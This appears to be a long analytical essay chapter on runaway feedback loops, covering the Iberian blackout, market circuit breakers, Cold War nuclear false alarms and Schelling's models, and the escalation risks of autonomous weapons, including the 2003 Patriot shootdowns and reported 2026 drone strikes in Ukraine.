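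Several things had brought the grid close to this point. In the half hour before, its power flows had twice begun to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage because the lines then carried less load. Spanish rules required many solar and wind plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when they cut output they also absorbed less, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain also allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420, and some generators had to stay connected only up to 435. That left almost no margin between permitted operation and disconnection, and some plants had set their protection to trip even earlier.

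The emergency system worked as its designers intended but still failed. Losing generators normally leaves a grid short of power and lowers its frequency, so the automatic defence cuts off customers to restore the balance. In this case the problem was too much voltage, and cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which if anything raises the voltage further. Ashby's law of requisite variety applies here because the defence was designed to respond to a different kind of disturbance.

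Slow manual control also contributed. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, partly because operators had disconnected some when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automating the reactors, so more automation is part of the remedy for this runaway, provided that it counteracts the deviation. The panel also wants solar and wind plants to adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, so that they correct deviations instead of amplifying them.

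Extra reactive-power capacity could have prevented the cascade, according to the panel's simulations. Some commentators blamed a shortage of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning and so slow changes in frequency, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with Europe. In the minute before the first large loss, according to Power Magazine, about 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar plants either cut their output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons.

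One set of disconnections did help. When the lines to France tripped, they cut Spain and Portugal off from outside support, but they also kept the failure from spreading, and the rest of Europe was barely affected apart from a small area of France near the border. Switches that protect equipment can speed up a cascade if they disconnect something the grid needs for control, or end it if they separate a failing region from a healthy one.

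### Market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges borrowed the term "circuit breaker" from electrical engineering for a rule that halts trading automatically when prices cross a limit. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not large enough to trigger them. Instead, the futures market paused for five seconds. CME Group (2010) claimed that the pause led to the rally by letting traders enter and change orders. The company was praising its own device, and one event can't show what would have happened without it. But the timing fits, and according to figures from regulators' staff, reported by the futures industry association FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause. An advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked, but according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*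 its members thought five seconds might be too short after major news.

A pause damps a fall in prices only if somebody uses it to bring in new buying. Nothing had happened to American companies between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, so there were bargains to buy once traders had a moment to look. During a real disaster, a pause would give traders time to confirm that the news was bad.

China's experience in January 2016 was much worse. Under a new rule that took effect on 4 January, trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 per cent, and the market closed for the day if it moved by 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the 7 per cent limit in about two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after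 four trading days.

The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had predicted in a 1994 model. If a halt looks likely, an investor who might want to sell later in the day has a reason to sell now, because selling may be impossible afterwards. Those sales bring the halt closer and give other investors a stronger reason to sell, so the limit becomes part of an amplifying loop. The Chinese rule made this worse by leaving only two percentage points between a short halt and closure for the day, so investors returned from the first halt knowing how near the second was.

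The rule was probably not the only cause. China's currency was weakening, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week. Shares also kept falling later in January, without the circuit breaker. The United States uses wider limits, at 7, 13 and 20 per cent. During the pandemic sell-off in March 2020, the 7 per cent limit halted trading on four days. Traders may have rushed to sell before those halts too, but this did not set off enough further selling to push prices down to the 13 per cent limit on any of those days.

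Traders had no time to sell ahead of the five-second pause in 2010, because it came half a second after the price started to plunge. The Chinese limits were public and took minutes to reach, so traders had time to sell first. Besides acting quickly, a trigger has to detect the right thing. Wang and Saxena tested the rule that American exchanges now apply to individual large shares, which compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. After a false headline, their simulated traders sold over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, and the rule did not stop trading in any of 300 runs. A trigger that reacted to a sharp fall within one minute stopped the crashes but occasionally gave false alarms. With 400 DeepSeek traders, it halted trading about 0.6 times in an ordinary hour.

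An exchange can halt a market because every order passes through its computers, but no institution has that position between two hostile armed forces. An exchange can also undo some of the damage, as American exchanges did after the flash crash when they cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if an action is irreversible and no monitor can intercept it, no halt imposed while the system is running changes the chance that it happens. Their proof does not apply to a system that can intercept such an action.

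## How warning and alert systems reacted to each other before AI

For most of the Cold War, American and Soviet nuclear forces monitored each other through radars, satellites and listening posts. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling used simple mathematics to examine whether fear alone could drive two such forces into war. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued 1980).

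### The burglar downstairs

In Schelling's example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Schelling asked whether a small risk could multiply in this way between two people who reason correctly.

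In his first model, it can't. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being the victim of one −0.5, so both sides prefer peace. Both also know there is a chance *P* that the other side will attack through madness or by mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*). If *P* is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so a rational player waits. If *P* is 60 per cent, the values are 0.1 and 0.2, so a rational player attacks.

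If each side's risk of launching an irrational attack is below 50 per cent, neither has a reason to attack, and each knows this about the other, so their mutual fear adds no further risk. If one side's risk is above 50 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, the first expects this, and both attack. The original risks therefore either stay as they were or turn into certain war. More generally, if a successful surprise is worth *h*, the threshold is 1 − *h*. When surprise is worth 0.9, a 10 per cent risk of an irrational attack is enough to bring both sides to the threshold, which is why crisis stability depends so much on what a first strike can gain.

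Fear compounds if people respond to danger by becoming more likely to shoot, rather than by calculating which choice is better. A burglar who sees that a householder is nervous becomes nervous himself, which frightens the householder more. Schelling noted that a pair of equations much like Richardson's for arms races describes this well. A committee can behave the same way even if each member is rational. If members need different amounts of evidence before they vote to attack, and chance affects who turns up, greater danger makes a majority for attacking more likely.

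A simplified illustration, not Schelling's own, shows how much this can add. Suppose that each side's chance of striking in a crisis is a base risk of 2 per cent plus *c* times the other side's chance. The two chances then settle at 2%/(1 − *c*) each, which is 4 per cent at *c* = 0.5 and 20 per cent at *c* = 0.9. Lowering *c* from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the chance from 20 to 10 per cent, as would halving the base risk. Nobody has measured *c* for any real pair of countries, and the formula fails as *c* gets close to 1, where it gives chances above 100 per cent.

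### Seagulls and aircraft

Schelling also described how fear can compound between players who do calculate, when a warning system makes mistakes. A radar operator can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or make the opposite mistake and provoke a war. With the same equipment, an operator who demands less evidence will miss fewer attacks but react to more false alarms.

When an attack seems more likely, a government has good reason to accept weaker evidence before striking. But this makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival is in more danger and accepts weaker evidence too, even though neither has decided to attack. If each side keeps adjusting to what it sees the other doing, the process settles only if the product of the two reactions is below 1, as with the two air-defence networks described earlier. Schelling allowed for an exception when the rival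 has a better warning system. Such a rival is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake has worse consequences, and a government may respond by demanding stronger evidence.

Both sides would be safer if both waited for better evidence, but neither wants to wait alone. In the simplest symmetrical version of the model, the best agreement is for neither side to have a warning system. Schelling doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement about sensitivity, because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers are ordered to wait, which an inspector cannot see. He thought it might be easier to make both systems better at telling aircraft from seagulls, and that the richer side might even pay to improve the other side's system.

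He also wanted both sides to protect the weapons they would use to retaliate. If those weapons are sure to survive an attack, neither side gains much by striking first, and neither has to react quickly to what may be a false alarm.

### When one side's precaution is the other's warning

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken argued in the 1980s that the danger now came from the military systems themselves. Each superpower had connected its warning sensors so closely to its weapons that a small signal in one place could put forces on alert thousands of miles away. Each side's sensors also monitored the other side's forces. If one side dispersed its bombers to protect them, the other might interpret this as preparation for an attack and take its own precautions. Bracken thought the two forces had in some respects become a single system.

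In normal conditions, officers check an unusual signal before acting on it, which keeps the loop gain low. Bracken pointed out that going on alert removes some of those checks. The gain therefore rises with the level of alert, so two opposing forces could absorb thousands of small disturbances and still escalate out of control after a large one.

He also worried about coincidences. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. A senior White House aide reportedly feared the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. In fact, the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on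 a planned exercise.

With more sensors, a headquarters will more often receive several alarming reports at once that all have innocent causes. If each kind of report has a 5 per cent chance of arriving on a given day for innocent reasons, a headquarters that follows 10 kinds will receive three or more on the same day about four times a year. One that follows 20 kinds will do so about 28 times a year.

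Bracken's main precedent is July 1914, when one country's mobilization led to another's, though many historians put more weight on deliberate decisions in Berlin and Vienna. Bracken's nuclear example, from April 1978, shows a correcting loop. Two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American coast, and the Americans raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. Soviet sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon pulled back. This loop has one negative link by Maruyama's method of counting, because the higher bomber alert led the submarines to move away.

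### The alert of October 1973

The alert of October 1973 is a harder test because it came during a war in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. Israel was fighting Egypt and Syria, a ceasefire had broken down, and Israeli troops had trapped an Egyptian army. According to Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon on 24 October warning that the Soviet Union might send in troops on its own if the Americans would not cooperate. Nixon was reportedly indisposed, so Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met other senior officials without him. Early the next morning they put American forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness.

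The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, explains the alert as an attempt to deter Soviet intervention. Citing CIA papers released much later, the news agency JTA reports that American officials also suspected a Soviet ship of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. In both accounts, the Americans treated Soviet moves as a warning and raised their own alert, which is half of the loop Bracken described.

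The Soviet leadership barely reacted. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended its meetings, later recalled that the defence minister wanted to mobilize troops in reply but Brezhnev preferred not to respond. The same day, the UN Security Council approved a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet troops, and the crisis eased. Israelyan's account is one man's memory, but it fits that outcome. The two navies in the Mediterranean were less restrained. The Soviet squadron grew to more than 90 ships by the end of October, and ships from each fleet followed the other's at close range.

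Nixon's secret nuclear alert of October 1969, meant to increase pressure over Vietnam, had even less effect. The Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that Moscow showed no concern and may not have noticed. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Nixon did not fully control even his own forces, because commanders resisted some orders and carried out others in ways that suited their organizations.

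The best evidence for Bracken's argument may be NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American general, saw the intelligence and advised against raising the American alert in response. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, but here too the exchange stopped because one side did not react. In none of these cases were both sides at a high level of alert at once, which was what Bracken feared most.

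### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. But no sensor had detected a launch. NORAD was testing new software with a simulated world war, and the test data had reached the live displays. The U.S. Space Force says NORAD meant to run the simulation on an off-line backup system.

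The cross-check was to look at the sensors themselves, which showed no attack that day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that American warning depended on two physically different kinds of evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

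While the officers checked, ten fighters took off, missile crews went on higher alert, and the president's airborne command post left without him. The test data ran for three minutes. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, or six, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, so the officers had time to spare.

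Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of investigation that testers could not reproduce the exact failure and that he could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money for it.

The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. In the story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, is told by phone at three in the morning that 250 missiles are on their way, and then in a second call that there are 2,200. He is a minute away from calling Carter when he learns in a third call that other warning systems show nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the number 2,200, and it also fits the hour better, because the June alarm began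 at 2:26 a.m. and the November one came later in the morning.

The June alarm came from a faulty 46-cent circuit. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, and then more 18 seconds later. Its officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing and the screens in different places disagreed. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was still following the alert procedure.

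### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began when equipment misread a real signal. Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new warning satellites. His screens showed one American missile launch and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

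Staff saw no launch in the satellites' optical images, but viewing conditions were too poor to rule one out. Ground radar was a better check, but it could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch, and Petrov had to report before then. Within a few minutes he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he did not fully trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. No missiles appeared on the radars, and investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

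Newspapers probably exaggerate when they call Petrov the man who saved the world. He had no authority to launch anything, his superiors could also have waited for the radars, and most of the details come from interviews he gave years later. Still, a report that the attack was real would have reached them when relations with Washington were very tense, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

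### Perimeter

The Soviet Union was also building Perimeter, a system that would need far fewer people to order a nuclear strike. Soviet planners feared that an American attack could kill the country's leaders before they had time to retaliate. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos if certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with political or military leaders. In most accounts, the leadership also had to switch the system on during a crisis.

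Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from the American analyst Bruce Blair, the journalist David Hoffman and Soviet veterans such as Valery Yarynich. They describe a semi-automatic system in which people took the last step in a launch, although popular accounts often call it a fully automatic doomsday machine. Outsiders cannot check how much freedom the officers had to refuse. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders cannot tell from this how it works now.

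People also disagree about whether Perimeter made war more likely. Yarynich defended it as a safeguard, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out an ambiguous warning. His argument is close to Schelling's point about gunfighters. Perimeter also responded to explosions, which are harder to mistake than a satellite signal. Blair, however, was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people with so much automation. The officers would have had no superior to consult, and they might have mistaken an accidental explosion during a communications failure for the start of a war. Because the system was secret, it also did little to deter the attack it was built to answer.

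### What kept the alarms from spreading

In the American cases, the main safeguard against false alarms was having independent sensors. Suppose that satellites and radars each give a false picture of an attack once in ten years, for ten minutes at a time. If the faults are unrelated, they will overlap about once in 2.6 million years. But if a shared fault gave both a false picture once a century, that figure would be irrelevant. Part of the American system was vulnerable to shared faults, since most radar data reached the other command posts only through NORAD's computers, while satellite data also reached them directly. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the two sources, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. This reduced the risk of overreaction but added a short delay.

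Long flight times made that kind of checking possible. Brzezinski's assistant William Odom had much less time on 3 October 1979, when an American radar indicated a missile from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". Hart and Goldwater attribute the false alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit.

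Doubt helped most when the false alarm looked implausible, as with an attack of only five missiles or numbers that changed at random. The simulation of November 1979 was designed to look realistic, so officers had to rely on the sensors. Doubt can also be mistaken. Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion after the June alarm and asked whether the same officers would have recognized a real attack that began with stray data. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when officers might have been quicker to believe them.

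Direct communication helped less. In 1973 the hotline carried a protest, and a letter between leaders set off the alert. After the November 1979 alarm, Brezhnev complained to Carter on 14 November, and a State Department official delivered the reply on 4 December, calling the complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable". Brezhnev seems to have been reacting to newspaper reports, and it is unclear whether Soviet sensors had detected the American alert. If they had not, the two forces were less tightly coupled that morning than Bracken feared. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether a future false alarm could start a chain reaction through Soviet warning systems, an official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

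Researchers can study these alarms only because none of them led to a nuclear war, and that limits what can be concluded from the record. If the chance of accidental war had been 1.7 per cent a year, the chance of forty years without one would have been about half, and even at 7 per cent a year it would have been about one in twenty. On the other hand, histories focus on the most frightening alarms and rarely mention the routine ones. In the eighteen months to June 1980, NORAD's system produced 3,703 routine conferences about unusual signals and 147 about possible threats. Only four went to the next level, and none reached the last one, which would have brought in the president.

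## How autonomous weapons could escalate faster than people can intervene

In November 1979, NORAD officers had time to check that no missiles were coming. Critics of autonomous weapons worry that in a crisis, machines on both sides could fire at each other many times before anyone has read the first report. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how that could happen. Altmann and Sauer both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article argues for a ban.

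### From a glint of sunlight to an exchange of fire

In one scenario, two countries are in a severe crisis, and each has deployed a swarm of drones that coordinate with one another close to the other's swarm. An attack at that distance would leave only a fraction of a second to react, so both sides let software respond without human approval. Sunlight glints off something, and one side's software classifies the flash as a rocket's flame. Its drones dodge or shoot. The other side's software classifies the sudden movement or the shots as an attack and responds. Each side also has a reason to program its drones to shoot early, because a drone that waits may be destroyed before it can shoot.

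Altmann and Sauer argue that people stopped Cold War false alarms because they had time to check again, and that armed forces competing for speed give up that time. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, adds that a war, unlike a stock market, has no arbiter to call "time out".

The evidence for some steps in this argument is much better than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
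|---|---|
| Opposing autonomous weapons operate close together | Partly observed: Russia and Ukraine both test them in the same war, but reports describe attacks on other targets |
| Competition rewards speed | Observed in missile defence, conjecture for many other weapons |
| A sensor misreads a harmless signal | Observed repeatedly |
| A weapon system responds without a person approving that shot | Observed |
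| The other side's system treats the response as an attack and answers at least as strongly, round after round | Conjecture |
| Neither side could test the interaction beforehand | Reasonable inference |

Altmann and Sauer base their argument about speed partly on statements by Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense. Work said in 2016 that the United States would let machines act alone only in tasks that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he admitted that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. His statements are good evidence of what a senior official expected, though not of what any country has since done. There is also an engineering reason to expect pressure to delegate decisions to machines. A remotely controlled drone has to send its pictures to an operator and wait for a command,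 so a drone that skips this exchange can shoot first.

Misreadings are almost certain given enough encounters. If a system misreads a harmless object once in a million encounters, the chance of at least one misreading after two million is about 86 per cent. So a chain of escalation will probably start somewhere, and the outcome depends on how the other side's system responds.

A country can't test its swarm against the enemy's real software because that software is secret. One reason for the secrecy, according to Scharre, is that an enemy who can predict a machine's response can exploit it, for example by provoking the machine into firing at the wrong thing.

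Altmann and Sauer support the idea of runaway escalation with two civilian cases, the $23 million book on Amazon and the 2010 flash crash. Neither case shows that weapons would respond to shots as reliably as the booksellers' programs responded to prices. Altmann and Sauer also limit their argument to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons, since an opponent without them cannot respond at machine speed.

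### Thirty rounds in a minute

Suppose that two systems each react to the other once every two seconds, and that a person needs a minute to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. The systems complete 30 rounds of reactions in that time. If the pair's loop gain is *g*, the last action is *g*³⁰ times as large as the first.

| Loop gain | After 10 seconds (5 rounds) | After 1 minute (30 rounds) | After 2 minutes (60 rounds) |
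|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.5 times | 237 times | 56,000 times |
| 1.05 | 1.3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| 0.9 | 59% | 4% | 0.2% |

These gains are invented, and nobody has published a measured one for two opposing weapon systems. But the table shows that the effect of speed depends on the gain. At a gain of 0.9, the exchange dies down sooner when the machines are faster. At 1.2, halving the time the person needs reduces the growth from 237 times to about 15 times, and slowing the machines to one round every four seconds has the same effect.

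People may need more than a minute to intervene. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it, which depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. If the system waits for approval before each shot, the operator has a chance to catch the error before it fires. If it keeps firing unless someone intervenes, the operator has to notice the problem and work out what is wrong while the harm continues. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to find a closed valve that should have been open, and two hours and twenty minutes to find another that had stuck open, even though they were at their controls the whole time with about 2,000 alarms in the room.

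Physical limits, most obviously ammunition, would stop the growth long before it reached 56,000-fold. If one side has 16 missiles, starts by firing one and increases its fire by 20 per cent a round, it runs out after about 14 seconds. That rules out a 237-fold increase, but a person who needs a minute to intervene would still be too late, because the launchers would have been empty for three-quarters of that time. Governments would then decide whether to treat the exchange as an accident or as the start of a war.

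Distance also affects how fast a loop can run. If two missile batteries are 60 kilometres apart and their missiles fly a kilometre a second, each shot takes a minute to arrive. If each side fires back only after a hit, a round takes two minutes, so people have time to intervene. But if each side fires as soon as its radar detects a launch, flight time hardly slows the loop. Between two drones 100 metres apart, a bullet takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so even waiting for a hit adds little delay. This is why the scenario places the swarms close together.

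Rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire, can also limit the gain. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, and never at whoever launched them, gives the enemy little to react to. A limit of one shot for each shot received would keep the exchange from growing, if the system counted correctly. But a system applies these rules to what its software detects, and the software can be wrong. In 2003 an American battery followed its self-defence rules and shot down a British aircraft that its software had misidentified.

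### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a ground radar and missiles that can destroy aircraft and ballistic missiles. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The pilot and navigator died.

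The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed that their battery was the target. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Royal Air Force's inquiry found several contributory causes: the equipment meant to identify the Tornado as friendly had failed, the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too wide, and the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

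FlightGlobal adds that the battery was working in "autonomous mode" because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. A person still had to approve the shot, and the newly trained operators accepted the computer's classification and fired.

Commanders then kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery detected what seemed to be a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and an operator brought the system to "ready". As Scharre explains, the battery was set to fire automatically at any threat once it was ready, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten. It fired at the nonexistent missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing the pilot. Army investigators never established why the Patriot's missile headed for the Hornet.

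According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also criticized the equipment used to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. In a passage Scharre quotes, the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed this equipment after it performed poorly in many training exercises.

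The operators' training made matters worse. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. An internal investigation criticized Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". Psychologists have found the same weakness, known as automation bias, in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automatic aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when correct instruments contradicted it.

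The two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements in the invasion, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The rate per flight was much lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, so a pilot's risk on one flight was roughly one in 20,000. The Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News.

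These shootdowns show a machine misclassifying a signal, people failing to correct it, and an automatic system firing when its operator didn't expect it to. They don't show a two-sided loop, because neither aircraft was responding to the battery. A third incident came closer. A Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 by mistake, and the pilot, reasonably taking this for a threat, destroyed the radar without killing anyone. Each side reacted to the other as an enemy, but the pilot's response was a human decision, and it ended the exchange.

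Scharre draws a more favourable lesson about human supervision from the same events. People failed to prevent the first mistaken shots, but they stopped the batteries once they understood what had happened. If a fully autonomous Patriot had made the same error about every Tornado, it could have kept firing until it ran out of missiles.

### What Russia and Ukraine are using in 2026

Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet in operation, although some defensive systems had long been able to find, track and hit incoming missiles or mortar shells without human intervention. They classed these systems as automatic rather than autonomous because the systems repeat set actions in a controlled setting and are mostly mounted on ships, trailers or fixed sites. The boundary has since become harder to draw. Ukraine, for example, is testing uncrewed platforms that detect and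 follow Russia's Shahed attack drones by themselves, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026). Automatic tracking does not mean the platforms can shoot drones down without approval, and Glavcom's report leaves unclear who would give the order.

The clearest reported case of an autonomous attack is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a small Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Operators are believed to have programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was meant to choose a target, such as a propane tank. It instead hit the wall of a nearby building.

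Ukrainian investigators based their conclusion on the drone's flight, hardware and code. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Like the other Molniyas that struck the city, it carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but had no antenna for contact with an operator. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could examine its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed the kinds of object it was trained to recognize. The code is the important evidence because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without an antenna might simply be following a fixed route.

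This account comes from one side in the war. The Times reporters saw two similar drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer they photographed was its product, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. It is unclear how many of these drones Russia uses. Ukrainian officials told the Times that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, but Kostenko (2026) reported in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews three days before the strike that Russia was already using them there on a large scale.

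Ukraine has similar weapons. According to the Ukrainian site Censor.net, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that the system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment without killing civilians. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an older, weaker claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, after operators had switched them to a "Terminator mode" with no human oversight. The claim came from a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry who spoke to New Scientist, and it remains unconfirmed.

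Outsiders know much less about automatic responses to cyberattacks. Ordinary security software blocks suspicious connections or isolates an infected computer without human approval, but it does not counter-attack. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told Wired about an American program called MonsterMind that could detect a foreign cyberattack and strike back automatically. He warned that attackers often work through computers in other countries, so the counter-attack could hit a bystander. His account does not establish whether anyone uses such a program today.

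None of these accounts describes two opposing autonomous systems escalating by themselves. The drones in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea attacked fuel tanks and vehicles, which do not return fire. Such escalation could still have happened without being publicly reported. Armed forces seldom publish their weapons' logs, and in a war where both sides are already firing as much as they can, a short exchange between machines might look like any other fighting.

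The drones in Ukraine also suggest a reason other than speed for giving up human control. Defenders jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that needs no link can keep going. This is useful even against a target that doesn't move, such as a petrol station, where split-second reactions matter little. But a drone without an antenna also cannot receive an order to stop. Nobody can intervene during its flight, so even a slow feedback loop could escalate out of control.

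### Would armed forces give up control?

Commanders and political leaders usually want to decide for themselves how far a conflict goes. Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks many predictions of AI-driven escalation ignore this. A weapon that fires at the wrong thing does not work well, and armed forces test their weapons before they rely on them. He reports that the American military has been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because AI is so hard to test fully. Altmann and Sauer accept that the danger of shooting down friendly aircraft is another reason to keep people involved.

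The Patriot's history suggests that wanting control of a weapon and testing it don't guarantee restraint. The US Army wanted control of its missiles, but it used them even though tests had revealed the identification fault that later contributed to the Tornado's loss. Competition makes restraint even harder, because two governments might both prefer to keep people in charge while each fears being the only one to do so. Schelling found the same difficulty with warning systems.

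Another objection is that faster decisions help only if deciding is the slow step. Horowitz makes this point about truck-mounted nuclear missiles, which survive by moving. An algorithm might find one within seconds, but someone still has to send its position to a weapon, and the truck may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. To disarm a country, an attacker would have to do this for every launcher at nearly the same time, while the defender hid them. The objection is strong for long-range strikes, but weaker for drones or ships at close quarters and for any system that reacts to a launch instead of an impact.

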